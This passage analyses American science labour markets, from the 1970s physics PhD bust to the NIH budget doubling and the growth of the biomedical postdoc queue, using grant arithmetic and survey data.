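Doctorates in physics peaked in 1971. Kaiser calculates that they had fallen by 47 per cent by 1980, compared with 42 per cent in mathematics, 31 per cent in chemistry and 30 per cent in engineering. Across all subjects the fall was only 8 per cent. History doctorates fell by 39 per cent, though the subject did not depend on defence contracts. The end of rapid growth in college teaching must have caused much of the fall in both physics and history, since teaching was the usual career for people with either degree. Numbers also fell because the government stopped exempting graduate students from the military draft at the end of the 1960s.

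Freeman (1975), in *Supply and Salary Adjustments to the Changing Science Manpower Market*, extended his analysis of pay and numbers to physics for 1948 to 1975. But pay is a less obvious explanation for physicists than for engineers. Folk's figures showed a shortage of engineers after the Korean War but none of scientists, and no especially severe shortage of people with doctorates. Science salaries may have begun to catch up in the early 1960s. In New York, the starting pay of physics graduates rose by 24 per cent between 1961 and 1964 and that of electrical engineers by 10 per cent, but figures from Berkeley show no such gap.

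Kaiser prefers to call the boom in physics a *speculative bubble*, the economist Robert Shiller's term for prices that investors' enthusiasm holds above any sober estimate of value. He argues that a doubtful statistic about Soviet graduates caused alarm, journalists and physicists amplified it, and Congress responded by funding fellowships that drew in more students. This account fits the politics of 1958 very well but is less convincing about the students, who had good reason to think that physicists were in demand. Someone who began a doctorate in 1962 could see that employers outnumbered applicants on the job register. Six years later, applicants outnumbered employers. That student made the same mistake as the students in the cobweb model, but relied on vacancies instead of salaries.

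Pay fell behind inflation once the jobs had gone. Starting salaries for new mathematics doctorates peaked in 1970 at $30,800 in universities and $47,600 in industry, in 1987 dollars, according to The Scientist's *Salaries on Rise for New Math PhDs*. In government they had peaked in 1965. Edward Connors, who tracked these salaries for the American Mathematical Society, remembered pay freezes in the mid-1970s.

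### Postdocs who could not move on

Some of the surplus went into temporary research posts. Ginther and Rosenbloom report that American universities had about 8,000 postdocs in 1960 and 16,000 in 1967, when about a third worked in the physical sciences, mathematics and earth sciences. A National Research Council study at the end of the 1960s described the postdoc years as mostly enjoyable, but the council titled its 1981 report on the subject *Postdoctoral Appointments and Disappointments*. Almost 40 per cent of people who took doctorates in chemistry and physics in 1972, and nearly 30 per cent in the biosciences, said they had extended their postdocs because they could not find other work.

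The total number of postdocs hardly grew, however. The first regular federal count found 18,101 in universities in 1979, which implies growth of about 1 per cent a year since 1967. The count probably missed some people, so true growth may have been faster, but it was certainly slower than the 10 per cent a year of the 1960s. By then fewer new doctorates were arriving in the physical sciences and many postdocs were staying longer, so the total alone would have shown a funder little sign of trouble.

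The American Physical Society panel traced physicists who had been postdocs in 1973, when over 40 per cent of the previous year's new doctorates held such posts. About 860 replied to the survey four years later. A quarter were still in postdocs or other university jobs with no route to tenure, another quarter had apparently reached the tenure track, and half worked outside universities, mostly in industry and federally funded laboratories. Between 10 and 15 per cent had left physics altogether. Most thought the postdoc had not helped them get job offers, and 30 per cent would have chosen a different field if they could start again. Fewer than half would recommend physics as a career.

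### How the market recovered

In 1971 the Department of Labor set up the Technology Mobilization and Reemployment Program, which helped unemployed engineers, scientists and technicians with job searches, moving costs and retraining. Retraining works best when employers cannot find workers with a particular skill, but in 1971 most employers had too few vacancies of any kind. Three-quarters of the junior physics faculty in the panel's survey who lost their posts found another within six months, usually through former professors and colleagues. Few had any success with advertisements, placement services or employment agencies. But these physicists came from the best departments, and contacts were far less useful to an aircraft engineer in Seattle whose colleagues had all lost their jobs at the same time.

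Physicists adjusted mostly by leaving the field. During the 1960s, over 3,000 more people with doctorates moved into American physics from other fields and from abroad than moved out. During the 1970s, about 10,000 people with physics doctorates left, mainly for neighbouring sciences and engineering, and the workforce was about the same size in 1980 as in 1970. Most of those who left seem to have used at least some of their training. Over 80 per cent of the former junior faculty were satisfied with the professional challenge of their new jobs and the chance to use their physics, although those who had left the field were among the least content.

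Fewer students also entered physics. New doctorates fell from about 1,700 a year at the peak to about 1,000 by the end of the 1970s. In 1970 Gruner had warned that if the annual number fell by even 200 or 300, employers might be short of physicists again by the late 1970s. It fell by nearly 700, but supply and demand roughly balanced because demand was also lower than he had optimistically assumed. Alpher and colleagues expected the number of openings to match the number of new entrants by the early 1980s. They found that theorists still faced a very tight market, while experimental nuclear physicists were already scarce because doctorates in that branch had dropped to 40 per cent of their peak.

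Engineering enrolment swung further, with first-year numbers more than doubling between a low in 1973 and a peak in 1982 as jobs and R&D spending recovered. Students who entered in 1973 graduated in about 1977, in small classes, into an improving job market.

Alpher and colleagues deliberately left students' reactions out of their forecast. They argued that those reactions take considerably longer than the time between unpredictable changes in research funding, so a model with cobweb feedback would be out of date before the feedback arrived. Their reasoning may also explain why the cycles in physics look so irregular.

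### Has the United States kept repeating the cycle?

The demographer Michael Teitelbaum argued in *Falling Behind?* (2014) that the 1960s boom was one of five rounds of alarm, boom and bust in American science since the Second World War. In each round, influential people warned of a shortage of scientists, the government expanded funding or training in response, and the graduates later faced a weak job market. Teitelbaum held that employers, universities and government agencies had an interest in raising the alarm, because they benefited from a larger supply of scientists whether or not there was a shortage.

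The alarms about shortages are well documented. They included DeWitt's ratio in the 1950s and the National Science Foundation's projected shortfall in the 1980s, for which the agency's head eventually apologised, according to Freeman and Salzman in *Engineering in a Global Economy*. *The Flow of New Doctorates* records that in 1990 a National Research Council committee also projected substantial shortages of biomedical doctorates by 2000, and that the president of the American Association for the Advancement of Science called for immediate action.

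There are reasonable objections to fitting the whole history to Teitelbaum's pattern. The shortage of the 1950s was partly real, as Folk's salary figures show, even though the most famous statistic behind it was wrong. The boom ended as Apollo finished its work, the United States left Vietnam and airlines stopped buying aircraft, all of which would have hurt engineers even if nobody had ever mentioned Soviet graduates. The pattern also covers little of what the extra scientists produced in the meantime, which a government might think worth a bad decade for the job market.

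His argument is strongest for physics, because the government created both the demand for researchers and the supply of them, then withdrew much of the demand. American universities had no shared way to limit their growth. Freeman and Salzman make this point about petroleum engineering, where two of the largest departments limited their growth for fear of a collapse and other universities took the students. Physics departments also expanded without coordination, on a larger scale, in the 1960s, when nearly 70 institutions began awarding doctorates in the subject shortly before jobs became scarce.

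## What did doubling the NIH budget do to young biomedical scientists?

In 1997 the US Senate voted 98 to 0 to endorse doubling the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in five years (Gomez Diaz, 2012, *Unintended Effects of Changes in NIH Appropriations*). Congress then raised the annual budget from $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003, after which it almost stopped growing. Biomedical scientists never faced a cut like the one that hit physics, but many young ones still struggled. NIH had already promised most of its later budgets to existing grants, and the students who entered during the boom graduated after it had ended.

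### The budget before and after 2003

Freeman and Van Reenen calculated that the NIH budget grew by 76 per cent in five years after adjusting for consumer prices. Biomedical research costs rose faster than consumer prices, and the increase was 66 per cent after adjusting for those costs instead. Over the previous decade, from 1987 to 1997, the budget had grown by only 40 per cent in real terms.

Growth then slowed to 3 per cent in 2004 and 2.2 per cent in 2005. The budget fell by 0.1 per cent in 2006 and did not change in 2007. Prices kept rising, so by 2007 the budget was worth 6.6 per cent less than in 2004, or 10.9 per cent less when adjusted using the index of research costs. NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni, said that even pessimists had not expected growth to fall below inflation. So even students and universities that planned for slower growth would have been too optimistic.

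Much of the increase did not last. In 2008 the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology expected the 2009 budget to be 13.4 per cent below its 2004 peak in real terms. That would have left it about 53 per cent above its 1998 level. If the budget had simply kept growing at its pace of 1987 to 1997, it would have been about 45 per cent higher by then. The surge gave NIH much more to spend in the years between, but the agency was heading back towards its old path. (Congress then gave NIH roughly $9 billion of temporary stimulus money for 2009 and 2010.)

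Ginther and Rosenbloom describe the doubling as a rise from $9.8 billion to $19.6 billion, which matches what NIH awarded in research grants alone in 1998 and 2004. The larger figures given for the doubling also include NIH's own laboratories, training and administration. Research grants took a year longer to double than the total budget, and stood at $18.5 billion in 2003.

### Why new grants swing more than the budget

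An R01, NIH's main research grant, usually lasts four years. Suppose NIH has a level budget of 100 and pays each grant in four equal instalments. Grants from the previous three years take 75, which leaves 25 for new ones. If the budget rises by 15 per cent, the old grants still take 75, and the money for new grants rises from 25 to 40, or by 60 per cent. If the budget falls by 10 per cent, only 15 is left for new grants, a cut of 40 per cent. Starting from a level budget,

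percentage change in new grants = length of grant in years × percentage change in budget

Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Gomez Diaz (2012), in *Magnified Effects of Changes in NIH Research Funding Levels*, call this the Rule of Four. It also works for grants of mixed lengths if their average length is used. In late 2012 they applied it to a 7.8 per cent cut due in January 2013 and calculated that new grants would fall by 31 per cent.

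A one-year budget increase can disrupt grant funding for a long time. Suppose an agency awards four-year grants, and its budget rises from $10 billion to $12.5 billion for one year and then returns to $10 billion. New grants double from $2.5 billion to $5 billion in the good year. The next year the agency has no money for new grants, because it has to pay the second instalment of those it has just awarded. In this simple model, the pattern repeats every four years indefinitely, as each large batch expires.

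Larson and colleagues modelled a budget that grows 14.9 per cent a year until it doubles from $10 billion to $20 billion, then stays level.

| Year | Budget ($bn) | Owed to earlier grants ($bn) | New grants ($bn) | Change in new grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 10.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0% |
| 1999 | 11.5 | 7.5 | 4.0 | +59% |
| 2000 | 13.2 | 9.0 | 4.2 | +6% |
| 2001 | 15.2 | 10.7 | 4.5 | +6% |
| 2002 | 17.4 | 12.7 | 4.7 | +7% |
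| 2003 | 20.0 | 13.4 | 6.6 | +38% |
| 2004 | 20.0 | 15.8 | 4.2 | −36% |

The number of new grants jumps again in 2003 because the large batch from 1999 has just expired. In 2004 it falls by more than a third, although the budget has not shrunk.

The real swings were smaller. Money for new grants rose by 31 per cent in 1999, and the largest fall by 2005 was 5 per cent. Two features of the real budget explain nearly all of the difference. Research grants had already grown by about 8 per cent in 1998, so commitments from earlier years took less than 75 per cent of the money. Growth in the research-grant budget also slowed over several years instead of stopping in one. The next table repeats the four-year arithmetic with Freeman and Van Reenen's research-grant totals, assuming steady growth of 8 per cent a year before 1999. The last column gives the changes that Larson and colleagues report.

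| Year | Research-grant budget | New grants, by the arithmetic | New grants, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | +15% | +30% | +31% |
| 2000 | +16% | +15% | +16% |
| 2001 | +15% | +8% | +4% |
| 2002 | +13% | +5% | +5% |
| 2003 | +10% | +12% | +10% |
| 2004 | +6% | +1% | +2% |
| 2005 | +3% | −4% | −5% |

The arithmetic is never off by more than about four percentage points. It also correctly shows a fall in new grants in 2005, even though the total for research grants rose by 3 per cent that year.

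These swings matter most to scientists without a grant. A scientist who won an R01 in 2003 had funding until about 2007, but one who was first ready to apply in 2005 had to compete for the money not already committed to existing grants.

### More applications and fewer awards

The share of R01 and similar grant applications that NIH funded, known as the success rate, held up during the doubling and fell sharply afterwards.

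| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First-time applicants** | | | |
| Applications | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| Awards | 1,545 | 1,720 | 1,384 |
| Success rate | 22.7% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| **Previously funded applicants** | | | |
| Applications | 13,666 | 16,325 | 19,822 |
| Awards | 4,782 | 5,730 | 4,677 |
| Success rate | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |

NIH made 6,061 of these awards in 2006, fewer than the 6,327 it had made in 1998, although its budget was twice as large. A good part of the money had gone into larger awards, which presumably allowed each laboratory to do more. The average new R01 rose from about $217,000 in 1997 to $345,000 in 2003 and $360,000 in 2006. If NIH had raised the 1997 amount only in line with consumer prices, the same money would have paid for about a third more new awards in 2006.

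*Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015) compares 2003 with the average for 1995 to 1998 across all types of NIH research project grant. In 2003, NIH made 47 per cent more awards, and the average award was 23 per cent larger after inflation. Applications had risen by 43 per cent, so the success rate stayed at about 30 per cent, with no sign of trouble.

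First-time applications for R01s rose by only 12 per cent in the four years to 2002, then by 23 per cent in the next two, just as the budget stopped growing. Most first-time applicants are newly hired assistant professors. According to Gomez Diaz, universities had spent their own money on new laboratories, expecting their scientists to run them on NIH grants. Those scientists had to apply even if the odds were poor.

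Established researchers also applied more often when their chances got worse. Freeman and Van Reenen explain this with a small model. Suppose a grant is worth V to a scientist, an application costs c in time and effort, and each application succeeds with probability p. One application is worth pV − c on average. A second adds

p × (1 − p) × V − c

because it only helps if the first one fails. If writing an application costs a tenth of what the grant is worth, a second is worthwhile for anyone whose chance is between about 11 and 89 per cent. A star with a 90 per cent chance applies once. If that chance drops to 60 per cent, the star applies twice. A scientist whose chance drops below 10 per cent gives up altogether.

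Winners of new R01 grants had applied an average of 1.7 times per award in 2003 and 2.1 times in 2007. Just over half of these winners had succeeded on their first attempt in 2003, compared with 28 per cent in 2007. Freeman and Van Reenen thought that resubmitting delayed a project by perhaps a year. Counting both first-time and established applicants, NIH received 3.3 applications per award in 2003 and 4.8 in 2006.

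NIH tried to protect newcomers. In 2006 it cut continuing grants by 2.35 per cent and used the savings for new researchers, and in 2007 it cut funding for existing projects again. First-time awards recovered to 1,663 that year, close to their 2003 level. NIH was less able to protect its own staff, and cut the number of principal investigators in its own laboratories by 9 per cent, from more than 1,000.

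### What was already getting worse

Some of the problems that people blame on the doubling predate it. The success rate for first-time applicants was 14.7 per cent in 2006, the lowest since at least 1980, but it had been only slightly higher in 1993, at 15.6 per cent. Applications had also shifted towards established scientists long before the doubling. In 1980 NIH received more applications from first-time applicants than from scientists it had already funded, but by 1998 previously funded scientists submitted twice as many as first-time applicants.

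The doubling's effect on the age at which scientists win their first R01 is the hardest to judge. The average age was 35.2 in 1970, 37.3 in the mid-1980s and 42.9 in 2005. Larson and colleagues attribute a two-year jump to the doubling, arguing that established scientists with more experience writing applications won most of the extra money. Freeman and Van Reenen see a long upward trend that the doubling neither caused nor corrected.

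Rough arithmetic supports Freeman and Van Reenen. If the doubling added two years to the average age, that age was about 41 beforehand, having risen by just over a quarter of a year annually since the mid-1980s. At that pace it would have risen by about two years between 1998 and 2005 anyway. The doubling may have brought some of the increase forward, since Gomez Diaz points to a steep rise soon after 1998, but the figures give little reason to think the average age in 2005 would have been much lower without it.

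However, the doubling did little to help newcomers. Between 1998 and 2003, NIH increased awards to previously funded scientists by 20 per cent and awards to first-time applicants by 11 per cent. Those five years of rapid growth gave NIH a chance to lower the age at which scientists become independent without taking money from anyone.

### Graduates who arrived after the boom

In 1998, the first year of the surge, a National Research Council committee warned that American universities were already producing more life-science doctorates than there were jobs for independent researchers, and urged restraint. Gomez Diaz records that some scientists criticised the advice and others ignored it.

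Laboratories needed people at once, and foreign postdocs were the quickest to arrive. According to Freeman and Van Reenen, much of the increase in postdocs during the doubling came from foreign-born scientists, about half of whom had earned doctorates outside the United States. Across all the sciences, American universities had as many postdocs on temporary visas as American postdocs in the mid-1990s, but from 1999 only the number on temporary visas grew.

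American students could not respond as quickly. An analysis by Paul Kincade and Howard Garrison, reported in The Scientist, found that the larger budget had brought no matching increase in new American doctorates and that a smaller share of graduates were taking postdocs. But Hur and colleagues report that admissions to biomedical doctoral programmes rose by 23 per cent over the five years.

In 1998, a biomedical doctorate took an average of 7.5 years to earn. At that pace, a student who started that autumn would finish in 2006, and one who started in 2003 would finish in 2011. Doctorate numbers closely followed this timetable. American universities awarded about 8,500 doctorates a year in the life sciences from 1998 to 2004. The number began to rise in 2005 and had grown by about 40 per cent, to about 12,000, by 2012. Nearly all of this growth came after NIH's budget had begun to lose value.

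The doubling probably accounts for only part of the increase. Admissions rose by 23 per cent during the boom, which would explain a little over half of the increase if the new students finished at the usual rate. Universities must have kept expanding after 2003, or admitted more students in life science fields that the admissions figure leaves out. Larger departments may have found it hard to shrink because their laboratories had come to rely on students' work.

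The share of life-science doctorate recipients with no definite employment at graduation rose from 27.6 per cent in 1998 to 37 per cent in 2012. Those shares imply that the number without a definite job grew from about 2,300 a year to about 4,400, while the number with one grew from about 6,200 to 7,600. The increase in graduates without a definite job equalled about 60 per cent of the total increase in graduates.

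These are not unemployment rates, because many people find a job in the months after they graduate. The recession that began at the end of 2007 must also have made the 2012 figure worse. But the number of graduates was growing before then, and most of the class of 2012 was already in graduate school.

The jobs that graduates did find were more often temporary. Among graduates with definite plans, the share going into a postdoc rose from 60.9 per cent in 1998 to a peak of 70 per cent in 2010. Ginther and Rosenbloom conclude that the doubling first raised the demand for postdocs and later raised their supply by more. This was the accelerator effect with a long delay, because the students drawn in by the budget growth graduated after it had stopped.

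The doubling added postdocs when many were already waiting for permanent posts. While the budget was doubling, the number of postdocs in the biological sciences grew by 18 per cent and the number of full-time senior faculty in the life sciences by 13 per cent. That gap is smaller than complaints at the time would suggest. The larger change came earlier, between 1987 and 1999, when the number of postdocs per tenured life-science faculty member rose from 0.54 to 0.77.

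The doubling may also have kept young scientists in postdocs for longer. Hur and colleagues compared biomedical postdocs with those in other sciences, using a government survey of people with American doctorates taken in 1995, 2001 and 2003. Biomedical postdocs surveyed after the budget began to rise had spent nearly six months longer in their current post than the trend in other fields would suggest. Among American citizens the difference was eight months. Foreigners on temporary visas had spent less time in their post than the trend would suggest, but that difference was only weakly significant.

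Kincade and Garrison had found instead that postdocs were becoming shorter for Americans. Both findings may be right, because the studies measured different things. Hur and colleagues counted the time people had already spent in a postdoc when they answered the survey. If fewer Americans were starting postdocs, the average would have risen even if nobody stayed longer than before. If people did stay longer, it was probably because laboratories could afford to keep experienced staff, who could wait for a better job.

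### Did the money produce more research?

There is surprisingly little evidence that the doubling produced the medical discoveries Congress wanted, although most scientists believe it did. Frederick Sachs pointed out in 2007 that the number of biomedical papers from American laboratories had grown steadily after 1999, with no sign of acceleration. Freeman and Van Reenen add that biology and medicine did not increase their share of American scientific papers between 1995 and 2005, although their share of the country's basic research budget rose.

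Counting papers gives a minor paper the same weight as a major discovery, so it misses any improvement in quality that larger grants made possible. The papers may also have been counted too early. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that civilian research spending raised productivity only after more than eight years, so much of the benefit of a grant awarded in 2002 might not have appeared until 2010 or later. These problems could have hidden gains from the larger budget, but they are not evidence that the gains existed.

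NIH ranks grant applications by score and funds them down to a cut-off, so scientists just above the line are much like those just below it. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared the two groups for 1980 to 2000 and found that winning a grant raised a scientist's output only a little, though by more for younger scientists. During the doubling, NIH gave most of its extra awards to older scientists, whose output would have risen less if the same pattern held.

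Their method isolates the effect of a grant well, but it is less informative about the effect of a surge in funding. Most of their data come from before the doubling. A scientist who narrowly misses a grant may revise the application and win the next year, or get money elsewhere, so for some people the comparison is between earlier and later funding. The method also covers only applications near the cut-off.

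A more serious objection is that estimates like Jacob and Lefgren's may be much too low because they count only the grant winner's papers. A laboratory's students, postdocs and staff also publish work of their own. Sattari, Bae and colleagues (2022), in *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output*, matched records of everyone employed on research projects to biomedical publications and found that NIH funding had its largest effects on papers that did not include the principal investigator as an author.

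Hur and colleagues compared the number of papers that biomedical postdocs had published over the previous five years with the trend in other fields. They found no significant change in either papers or conference presentations. They estimate that papers increased by about 9 per cent, but the margin of error runs from 3 per cent fewer to 23 per cent more, so the data are consistent with both no benefit and quite a large one.

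The survey is also a poor test of the doubling as a whole because it covered only people with American doctorates, which left out the foreign-trained postdocs who filled many of the new jobs. It also measured output per person. If laboratories hired 18 per cent more postdocs and each was as productive as before, total output would have risen by 18 per cent but the average would not have changed. In later data, Ginther and Rosenbloom found that universities with more postdocs had higher research productivity, although that could be because strong universities attract more postdocs.

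Hur and colleagues did find one large effect, a 44 per cent rise in the number of papers by foreign postdocs with green cards (permanent residence). The researchers suggest that people who had gone through immigration were a more select and motivated group. But the sample included only 492 green-card holders, and the study tested four outcomes in each of three groups, so at least one surprising result was fairly likely by chance.

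American publications might have grown more slowly without the doubling, since laboratories in other countries were expanding and competing for the same scientists. Freeman and Van Reenen accept that the doubling could have led to more and better science. They still argue that the data fit their view that NIH would have got more from the same money by spending it more evenly. The data do fit, but they would look much the same if the timing of the spending had made no difference. Their case against the surge rests more on the theory of adjustment costs and on what happened to careers than on any measured loss of research.

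Sampat (2024), in *Doubling Down*, calls the effects of the doubling "mixed, at best." His instinct is that it did little for innovative research, though he says that counterfactuals are difficult. He was answering a proposal to double the budget again to produce new medicines. Some evidence supports that proposal, since about a quarter of important drugs received NIH funding late in their development, and nearly all of them have indirect links to publicly funded research. Those links are evidence that NIH's research is useful to drug companies, but they don't measure how many more drugs came from doubling the budget in five years instead of ten.

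## Why did the surplus of postdocs last, and has it ended?

In the cobweb model, a surplus corrects itself because students see graduates struggling to find work and fewer enter the field, so graduating classes are smaller one training period later. American physics roughly followed this course in the 1970s, when the number of new doctorates fell by about 40 per cent. In biomedicine, however, the number of postdocs kept rising until 2010, although the NIH budget had stopped growing in 2003, and the number of new doctorates rose for even longer. Several causes kept the surplus going, and most of them began before the NIH budget doubled.

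### What a grant buys

The number of students and postdocs in a field depends on the field's grant funding and is not coordinated with the number of permanent research jobs. Ginther and Rosenbloom blame this lack of coordination for much of the growth in postdocs. Between 1979 and 2023, the number of postdocs at American universities rose nearly fourfold, while the number of graduate students about doubled. Full-time science and engineering faculty grew by 88 per cent between 1977 and 2017.

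Pool, Wagner and colleagues counted the people working on NIH grants in 2009. Research project grants supported an average of six full- or part-time positions each, and students and postdocs held over a fifth of all NIH-funded positions. That is roughly one trainee per grant. A professor who keeps one grant for 30 years and has one trainee at a time, each staying four years, will train seven or eight people.

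A field run this way produces many more would-be professors than it needs, even when its budget is steady. The cobweb model can explain the extra trainees a surge brings in, but not this permanent excess.

### How many successors does a professor train?

Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue (2014), in *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings*, estimated that an American engineering professor trains an average of 7.8 new PhDs over a career. They called this the field's *reproduction number*, after the term in epidemiology for the number of people each infected person goes on to infect. If the number of professors stays constant, each needs one successor, so only about 13 per cent of graduates (1 divided by 7.8) can become professors.

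Growth helps less than funders might hope. In a field of 1,000 professors whose careers last 30 years, about 33 retire and about 260 people graduate each year.

| Annual growth in professors | Posts open in a year | Share of graduates who can get one |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33 | 13% |
| 2.5% | 58 | 22% |
| 5% | 83 | 32% |
| 10% | 133 | 51% |

During the NIH doubling, the number of senior life-science faculty grew by about 2.5 per cent a year. Even at that pace, more than three-quarters of the graduates in this example would need another kind of job. Growth raises the share who can become professors only while it continues, because the new professors train students too.

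A high reproduction number is harmless if graduates want to work outside universities and employers there want to hire them. Many engineers with doctorates go into industry by choice. The number is a better guide to disappointment in fields such as biology, where most graduates take a postdoc to prepare for independent research.

### Later retirement

Until 1994, American universities could make professors retire at 70. When that ended, some stayed on, and fewer posts opened for younger scientists. In the example above, lengthening careers from 30 to 35 years would cut retirements from 33 a year to about 29. The cut would be deeper in the years just after the change, because hardly anyone would reach the new retirement age.

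According to Ginther and Rosenbloom, Ghaffarzadegan and Xu (2018) simulated the end of mandatory retirement for professors and found that universities hired roughly 20 per cent fewer young scientists into tenure-track posts as a result. The result depends on how long the simulated professors stay. A reduction of that size is plausible, and it came at a bad time for the students who entered during the doubling. But the law applied to every subject, so it cannot explain why postdocs piled up in biology in particular.

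### Replacements from abroad

In a closed labour market, worse career prospects eventually reduce the number of researchers. Gomez Diaz and two colleagues built a simulation of American biomedicine in which this correction is weak, because laboratories replace people who leave with recruits from countries where research jobs are scarcer. They also suggested that the best scientists may leave first because they can change careers most easily, with less experienced ones taking their places.

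Foreign scientists are a large part of the postdoc workforce. In biomedicine in 2023, the share on temporary visas was 35 percentage points higher among postdocs than among new recipients of American doctorates, according to Ginther and Rosenbloom. Across all fields, universities told the government in 2024 that 24,512 postdocs had earned their doctorates in the United States and 21,647 abroad, and could not say where another 23,718 had earned theirs, according to NCSES's *Imputation for nonresponse in totals for postdoctoral appointees*.

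Three-quarters of the later growth, however, was domestic. Garrison, Justement and Gerbi (2016), in *Biomedical science postdocs*, report that between 2003 and 2009 the number of biomedical postdocs who were American citizens or permanent residents rose from 13,583 to 18,030, while the number on temporary visas rose from 17,677 to 19,113. By then the American students drawn in by the doubling had begun to graduate.

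### The postdoc as a queue

Andalib, Ghaffarzadegan and Larson (2018) modelled the postdoc as a queue for tenure-track jobs. The length of any steady queue is

people waiting = people who join each year × average years they wait

If 10,000 people a year start a postdoc and stay for 3.7 years, there are 37,000 postdocs. If they stay six months longer, there are 42,000, even though no more people start each year. Longer stays do not create professorships, so the chance of getting one stays the same.

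Ginther and Rosenbloom report that Andalib and colleagues found that 17 per cent of scientists who join the postdoc queue eventually get a tenure-track job. The figure comes from the Survey of Doctorate Recipients, a government survey that follows people with American doctorates through their careers. The odds were better for winners of competitive NIH fellowships, but still poor. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* reports that 27 per cent of those who began such fellowships between 1992 and 1994 had tenure or a tenure-track post eight years later.

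People can keep waiting for a tenure-track post even when their chance of getting one is only 17 per cent. Suppose a postdoc gives up $20,000 a year in pay for four years, or $80,000 in total. Someone who knows the odds should take the postdoc only if a tenure-track post is worth at least $470,000 more to them than the alternative. Someone who thinks their chance is 50 per cent needs to value it at only $160,000 more. Optimists will therefore keep taking postdocs long after the average person should have stopped.

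The cost may be higher, because the loss of pay continues after the postdoc ends. Kahn and Ginther (2017) compared American-trained biomedical doctorates who took a postdoc with those who went straight into other jobs. Those who took postdocs had been more productive researchers, yet employers later paid them substantially less, and the gap lasted up to 15 years after the doctorate. A postdoc helped them get a tenure-track research job, but from about 2000 the share who got such a job within ten years of graduating fell sharply.

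This comparison was between people who had made different choices, so some of the pay gap may reflect their preferences. Scientists who take a postdoc may care less about money and might have accepted a lower salary anyway. But they also had stronger research records than the people who skipped it, which should have raised their pay. Diethorn and Marschke have since found that the penalty arises when people move to jobs that do not use their postdoctoral training. That would explain why postdocs who go into other work gain so little from the extra years.

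Fellowships that scientists win themselves have a better record than postdoc jobs paid from a professor's grant. Jacob and Lefgren (2011) compared narrow winners and losers of NIH postdoctoral fellowships, and found that the winners published more and later received more NIH money. But fellowships and training awards support only a small share of postdocs.

Kahn and Ginther also found that the share of new doctorates who went into a postdoc was roughly stable between 1980 and 2010. Postdocs became more common among graduates with definite plans, but a smaller share of graduates had definite plans by then. About 44 per cent of all graduates had a postdoc lined up in 1998, and about the same share did in 2010 if the proportion with definite plans was the same that year as in 2012. The number of postdocs grew mostly because there were more graduates and more foreign recruits, and probably because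 people stayed in postdocs longer.

Longer waits don't always indicate a surplus. Jones and his co-authors argue that scientists need more training as research becomes more complex. That could explain why waits lengthened slowly over several decades, but it doesn't explain well why they would increase within a few years of a budget surge.

### A short burst of money in 2009

The stimulus money that Congress gave NIH during the recession helped create thousands of jobs, according to a government report described in Grant's *Job Creation, NIH Style*. Some of it paid for supplements that helped laboratories hire or keep postdocs, The Scientist reported. The money was due to run out quickly, so it offers a rough test of how postdoc numbers respond to a temporary surge in funding.

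The number of new biomedical doctorates with definite plans for a postdoc rose by 500 between 2008 and 2009, and the recorded number of biomedical postdocs rose by 10 per cent between 2009 and 2010. But the government also improved its survey in 2010. *Reporting improvements contribute to rise in counts of postdocs employed in academia* (2013), a summary of the official findings, attributed the increase to both better reporting and real growth.

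Better counting in the new survey may explain much of the rise in postdocs in 2010. NCSES's *Graduate students, postdoctoral appointees, and doctorate-holding nonfaculty researchers* also covers scientists with doctorates who are neither postdocs nor faculty. The same part of the survey counts both groups, and the number of these other researchers jumped by 52 per cent that year, far too much to be real growth. Postdocs rose by 10.3 per cent in biology, neuroscience and health, and by 8.8 per cent in all other fields. If better counting caused all of the increase in the other fields and raised the biomedical count by the same percentage, the NIH money added only about 560 biomedical postdocs. The stimulus also paid for research in the other fields, so some of their growth was probably real and the true figure higher.

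The recession complicates the test too. Companies hired fewer scientists in 2009, so some graduates who would have gone into industry probably took postdocs instead.

The number of biomedical postdocs fell sooner than expected, from 40,970 in 2010 to 38,719 in 2013, a drop of 5.5 per cent. Garrison and colleagues point out that the decline began in 2011, while laboratories were still spending stimulus money. Hiring can stop well before the money runs out. A professor whose two-year grant began in September 2009, for example, had little reason to offer anyone a new two-year post in 2011.

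The test suggests that a two-year burst of funding raises postdoc numbers modestly and briefly. A five-year surge had a much larger effect, probably because it lasted long enough to bring in new doctoral students as well.

### Graduates begin to turn away

The market did eventually correct itself in part, as fewer graduates went on to postdocs. The number of new biomedical doctorates with definite plans for a postdoc dropped from 4,397 in 2010 to 3,667 in 2013, although the number of graduates was still rising. Over those three years, about 1,500 fewer people entered postdocs than if entry had stayed at its 2010 level, which would explain roughly two-thirds of the fall in the total number of postdocs. Garrison and colleagues found some evidence that people were also staying in postdocs for less time.

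These graduates had good reason to reconsider, because the job market had worsened. Among biomedical scientists within four years of their doctorates, unemployment rose from 1.0 per cent in 2001 to 3.2 per cent in 2012. The number of postdoc positions advertised in the journal Science fell by more than two-thirds between 2007 and 2011. Garrison and colleagues suggest that the doubling, and later the stimulus, may have softened the effect of the discouraging reports that had appeared since the 1990s. If so, the extra money helped delay the correction.

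It is hard to say how much of the fall in postdoc numbers was due to scarcer grants. The number of R01 and similar grants declined by 11 per cent between 2003 and 2012, but postdoc numbers rose for most of that time. Garrison and colleagues thought that laboratory closures, or the rising cost of a postdoc as grants lost purchasing power, might have reached a critical point after 2010. They could not separate these explanations from a decline in graduates' interest in postdocs.

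### More grants, fewer postdocs

After 2017, the number of R01 grants NIH awarded rose by 31 per cent, which should have created many more postdoc positions, yet the number of biomedical postdocs fell by 7 per cent. Over the same period, the number of biomedical faculty rose by 2 per cent and the number of new doctorates by 7 per cent, according to Ginther and Rosenbloom.

Between 2017 and 2022, the number of principal investigators on NIH grants rose by close to 8,700 and the number of graduate students by 5,300, while the number of postdocs fell by about 1,100, from 30,000. Laboratories were evidently still hiring, and most likely used more students because they could not find enough postdocs at the pay they offered. The pandemic kept some foreign scientists away between 2019 and 2021, but their numbers had recovered by 2023, while the number of American postdocs had not.

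Replacing postdocs with students eased the immediate shortage but did not lower the reproduction number, because the students do the same kind of work and then become graduates looking for jobs.

### A record in 2024

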